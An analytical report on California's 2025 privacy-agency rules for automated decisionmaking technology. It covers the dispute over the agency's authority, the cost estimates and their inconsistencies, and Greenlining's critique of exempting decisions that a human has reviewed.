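The California Chamber of Commerce led the business side. In its February comments, CalChamber (2025) argued that the draft rules turned a limited privacy law into broad regulation of AI and created opt-out rights that the statute does not contain. It wanted the opt-out limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. At a February 19 hearing, the Chamber's Ronak Daylami told the agency that the rules went "far beyond the agency's express statutory authority", according to the Daily Journal's *Tech industry clashes with California privacy agency over AI data rules*.

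Eighteen legislators made much the same case that day in the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025). They wrote that Proposition 24 does not mention AI and that the Legislature had never authorised the agency to regulate it. They added that lawmakers had debated many AI bills in 2024 and that the governor had signed almost 20 of them. They asked the agency to "redraft all of your regulations".

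Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the letter's lead signer, confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Chamber had drafted it (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule*, 2025). The Chamber declined to say whether it had played a role. The Chamber's authorship does not make the argument wrong, but it does mean the letter is not an independent reading of Proposition 24.

Governor Newsom followed on April 23, according to Fisher Phillips' *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules*. He wrote that the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. He added that his office had spent a year warning the agency's staff about costs and unintended consequences. Tom Kemp, the agency's new executive director, answered only that the board was still refining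 the draft.

On the other side, 28 organisations, including the state's labour federation, the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and unions of nurses, actors and screenwriters, signed an open letter dated April 15, which TechEquity (2025) published. They argued that voters had ordered these rules in 2020, so the agency had no need to wait for the Legislature. They also pointed out that many of the business groups telling the agency to defer to the Legislature were opposing its bills on automated decisions.

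Greenlining did not sign that letter, but it made a similar argument in June, writing that voters had approved Proposition 24 because businesses had too great an information advantage over consumers. It was citing voters' support for a measure it had declined to endorse in 2020.

Proposition 24 never mentions AI, as the legislators said, but its clause on automated decisionmaking technology can cover a model that scores job applicants. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, argued that the law required a broader definition than the agency had chosen, because the statute covers predictions of people's behaviour and performance at work and the agency's definition left many of them out (EPIC, 2025).

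The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected both arguments in *FSOR Appendix B*, its written replies to comments. It told businesses that the ADMT clause is not limited to "solely" automated decisions, and that other provisions let the agency adopt further rules to advance the law's purposes. It told critics of the cuts that workplace predictions remain covered when a business uses ADMT to make a significant decision based on them. It said the definition was within its authority "both as proposed and revised".

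In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency explained that it narrowed the definition to simplify implementation "at this time" and to bring it closer to other jurisdictions' laws. The agency never conceded that its broader drafts were unlawful, and it said it might revisit the definition later.

The agency also had practical reasons to compromise. KQED reported that Mactaggart had warned in April that industry lawsuits could overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork. The agency had to finish by November 2025 or start the rulemaking again, which made a complete redraft risky. The argument about its authority probably had an effect more because it raised the prospect of lawsuits and political trouble than because its reading of the statute was persuasive.

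### What the rules would cost

Many of the cost figures in the dispute cover much more than automated decisions. The same package of rules included annual cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and updates to older CCPA rules. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, written for the agency, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the whole package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year and eliminate 98,000 jobs in the state. They expected the economic effect to turn positive later.

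In a letter mostly about ADMT, the 18 legislators quoted the cost and the job losses but left out the later gains. They also warned of $1 billion a year in "ongoing costs" in addition to the first-year cost. That figure appears to be the ten-year average in CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), an average that already includes the higher first-year cost.

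The Chamber publicised criticism of the estimates by CMC (2024), a consultancy. CMC broke the $3.5 billion down into $2.1 billion for cybersecurity audits, $0.8 billion for the ADMT rules, $0.4 billion for the updates and $0.2 billion for risk assessments. It thought these figures were too low, partly because they counted only wages and payments to contractors and ignored how consumers and businesses would react to the rules.

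The estimates before and after the cuts were as follows:

| Estimate | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year cost | ADMT rules only | $834 million | $143 million |
| First-year cost | Whole package | $3.5 billion | About $1.25 billion |
| Ten-year cost | Whole package | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Businesses under the ADMT rules | Businesses subject to the CCPA | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
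| Ten-year benefit | Avoided losses from cybercrime | $186 billion | $282 billion |

Staff estimated the fall from $834 million to $143 million, according to a CalMatters report published by Jefferson Public Radio as *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway to*. The report describes these figures as the cost of complying with the rules in general, but they must cover the ADMT rules alone, because $834 million matches CMC's figure for those rules and the whole package was to save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, according to the National Law Review (2025).

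CalMatters also reported the least certain of the estimates, that the cuts would release 90 per cent of the businesses that originally had to comply. The agency estimated that 10 per cent of the 52,326 businesses subject to the CCPA would still be covered, based on its own "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use ADMT. The 90 per cent figure is therefore right only if the earlier draft covered all 52,326, which Behnke and colleagues treated as the highest of three scenarios. In their lowest scenario, the earlier draft covered a quarter of those businesses, and the cuts would have released about 60 per cent of that quarter.

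The ten-year saving for the whole package also comes partly from a change in which costs are counted. Besides cutting requirements, the California Privacy Protection Agency decided that businesses should already be following a cybersecurity framework under existing law, so it stopped counting some of the audit work as a cost of the new rules. Audits still make up 71 per cent of the remaining $4.8 billion. The ADMT rules make up 9 per cent, or $448 million, roughly $86,000 over ten years for each of the 5,233 businesses.

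The $282 billion benefit has no bearing on whether the ADMT rules are worth their cost, because it consists entirely of business losses that the agency expects audits and risk assessments to prevent by reducing cybercrime. The estimate also rose, oddly, by $96 billion after the agency eased the audits and phased them in more slowly. The agency says this is because the reduction in crime accumulates once the rules are fully in force, but that was true of the earlier version too.

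Other figures in the agency's papers warrant similar caution. Estimated first-year costs fell by 64 per cent, but predicted job losses fell only from 98,000 to 92,000. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the cost of a less stringent alternative at $7.8 billion, more than the cost of the adopted rules. This is probably because staff updated the estimate for the rules but not for the alternatives.

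The agency responded to complaints about cost by saying that most of the benefits, such as transparency, control over personal data and less discrimination, could not be given a dollar value. This is a reasonable position, but it leaves the ADMT rules with an estimated cost and no estimated benefit. Anyone who compares only the numbers will conclude that fewer ADMT rules are always better.

The cuts did not satisfy the Chamber. When the board adopted the rules in July, CalChamber (2025) said they would significantly harm the economy and that suggestions from Newsom and the legislators seemed to have "fallen on deaf ears". That complaint is hard to reconcile with the final text, which limits the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement, much as the Chamber had asked in February.

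### Greenlining's case against relying on human review

Greenlining set out its objections in *Proposed Regulations on CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025), a letter by Angel Lin, a technology equity fellow. Lin wrote that the May draft left the agency "effectively toothless" and may have been influenced by industry. She objected mainly to the change from "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace", which exempted tools from the rules if a person reviewed their output.

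She argued that people already take part in nearly all the decisions where biased algorithms do the most harm. Licensed appraisers sign off on automated home valuations, managers choose from applicants that software has filtered, and loan officers approve interest rates that an algorithm has set. If bias remains after these reviews, exempting reviewed decisions leaves out many of the people the rules should protect.

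Lin gave several reasons why reviewers miss bias. Most have little training in how the tool works. Both novices and experts are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement. According to research she cited, this is more likely when the output fits a racial or gender stereotype. Employers may also set workloads that leave no time for a real review.

Her statistics are weaker than the argument they support:

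- She wrote that Black homeowners in formerly redlined neighbourhoods receive valuations 21–23 per cent lower than similar white homeowners, citing the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group. The figure alone does not show whether the gap comes from the software, the appraisers or the past sale prices that both rely on.
- She wrote that Black applicants pay interest rates "5.6% higher" when algorithms set them. Read literally, this would turn a 6 per cent loan into one at about 6.3 per cent. Some readers may take it to mean 5.6 percentage points, which would be nearly 12 per cent. The letter also does not say whether the borrowers had similar credit.
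- She wrote that doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case and that the system had an "80% error rate". Her source is an Associated Press report on a lawsuit, so these are better treated as allegations than as findings.

The Cigna error rate also seems to cover only denials that patients appealed. If patients appealed 10 of 1,000 denials and won 8, the reversal rate would be 80 per cent, but nobody would know how many of the other 990 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower.

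The letter does not compare reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, so even if all the figures are right, they show only that bias can survive human review, not how much bias review removes. The agency's choice depends on that comparison, since it exempted reviewed decisions on the ground that unreviewed ones are "higher-risk". Its reply to Greenlining's points cites no evidence of that higher risk either.

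The Cigna example may support the agency's definition. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case has not "reviewed and analysed" anything, so a system like that would still count as ADMT. The example better shows that the agency will have to check what reviewers do.

### Greenlining's proposed wording and the agency's reply

If the agency kept its definition, Greenlining wanted two additions to the conditions for human involvement:

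- The reviewer would have to analyse a "thorough description" of the tool's logic, which the developer would supply.
- The reviewer would need "sufficient authority, resources, and time" to make or change the decision. The agency's text required only authority.

The addition about time would have made it harder for an employer to avoid the rules by giving a recruiter two minutes to review each rejected application. The addition about the tool's logic could have had a larger effect, because a business whose supplier refused to describe the tool could not have claimed the exemption.

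Lin criticized the rules for setting no benchmarks for whether reviewers can spot biased data or explain a tool's reasoning, but neither of her additions sets any. If trained reviewers with plenty of time still defer to machines, testing the tool beforehand would probably do more good. Lin wrote that this burden should fall on developers, but she did not ask the agency to restore the testing requirements it had just cut.

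The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected the additions. Its reply summarises the comment in the letter's own words but does not name Greenlining. The agency said that a reviewer required to analyse a tool's output must already devote "the necessary time and resources" to that analysis. It also pointed out that other laws prohibit discrimination and that risk assessments can identify it.

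The reply gives Greenlining part of what it wanted, because advocates can now cite it against a business that rushes its reviewers. But the reply only explains the rule and is not part of its text, so it offers less certainty than adding the words "and time" to the rule would have.

EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* (2025) argued that an employer could "self-certify" out of the rules and that "even a modicum of human involvement" would be enough to avoid them. Consumer Watchdog feared that people would monitor decisions "in name only". The text requires more than the coalition claimed, since a reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information. The agency replied that a business cannot certify itself out of coverage, because using ADMT without following the rules breaks the law.

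That is correct as law, but violations may be hard to find. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, had raised this problem in February about the broader 2024 draft. CDT (2025) described an employer whose policy lets humans make the final decision, although in practice they may never do so. If the employer decides its tool is not ADMT, it doesn't tell workers about the tool, and neither they nor the agency has an obvious reason to investigate. CDT cited New York City's trouble implementing Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring tools. Other commenters told the agency that businesses had avoided that law by pointing to human involvement.

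### Tools that advise and ordinary software

Greenlining preferred a different definition, which the board had considered on April 4 as "Alternative 1". It covered computational processes that materially affect consumers and produce a score, classification or recommendation that a business uses to "assist or replace" discretionary human decisions. A hiring tool would count even if a recruiter carefully reviewed every score. Businesses could no longer avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, so the agency would not have to judge the quality of each review.

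Businesses objected that such broad definitions cover ordinary software. In a February letter that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) published, one commenter said the earlier draft would regulate everyday human decisions "simply because those decisions rely in some part on software". Even after the cuts, others complained that the rules might cover routine programs for hiring, tracking safety or calculating bonuses. One conceded that basing a decision solely on a calculator was "perhaps not advisable" but argued that such a decision should be exempt.

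The objection has some force against "assist", because most office software assists somebody's decision. But Alternative 1 covers only tools that use methods such as machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics, and only decisions that are discretionary and matter to the consumer. It would almost certainly exclude a calculator, though it might include a spreadsheet that ranks employees for promotion, which is the kind of use Greenlining wanted to cover.

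The agency took a middle position. It kept the exemption for calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools but refused to exempt them when they replace human decisions, because that would let businesses use them to get around the rules. It also declined to exempt the search software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants. The rules apply if such a search rejects people without human involvement.

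### Notice after an adverse decision

Greenlining also asked the agency to restore the notice that businesses would have had to send after an adverse decision. Lin argued that people cannot question a decision or suspect bias if they don't know an algorithm was involved. She compared the notice to those federal credit law already requires.

The agency said it had removed the notice to reduce how many notices businesses must send, and that people would still learn about the tool from the notice they get before it is used. But the two notices serve different purposes. Someone applying for an apartment has little reason to study a notice about automated decisions until the landlord turns them down, and by then they may have forgotten it.

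Restoring the old section would have helped fewer people than the letter suggests. Lin mentioned people denied jobs and public benefits, but the 2024 version excluded rejected job applicants, and the CCPA generally does not apply to government agencies. Restoring the section would mainly have helped people refused housing or some kinds of credit, and workers whose employers cut their pay or suspended, demoted or dismissed them.

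In announcing the letter, Lin urged the agency to "close these loopholes" and put civil rights ahead of industry's convenience. The agency made no substantive changes after the June comments. Greenlining is not known to have commented publicly on the rules since then.
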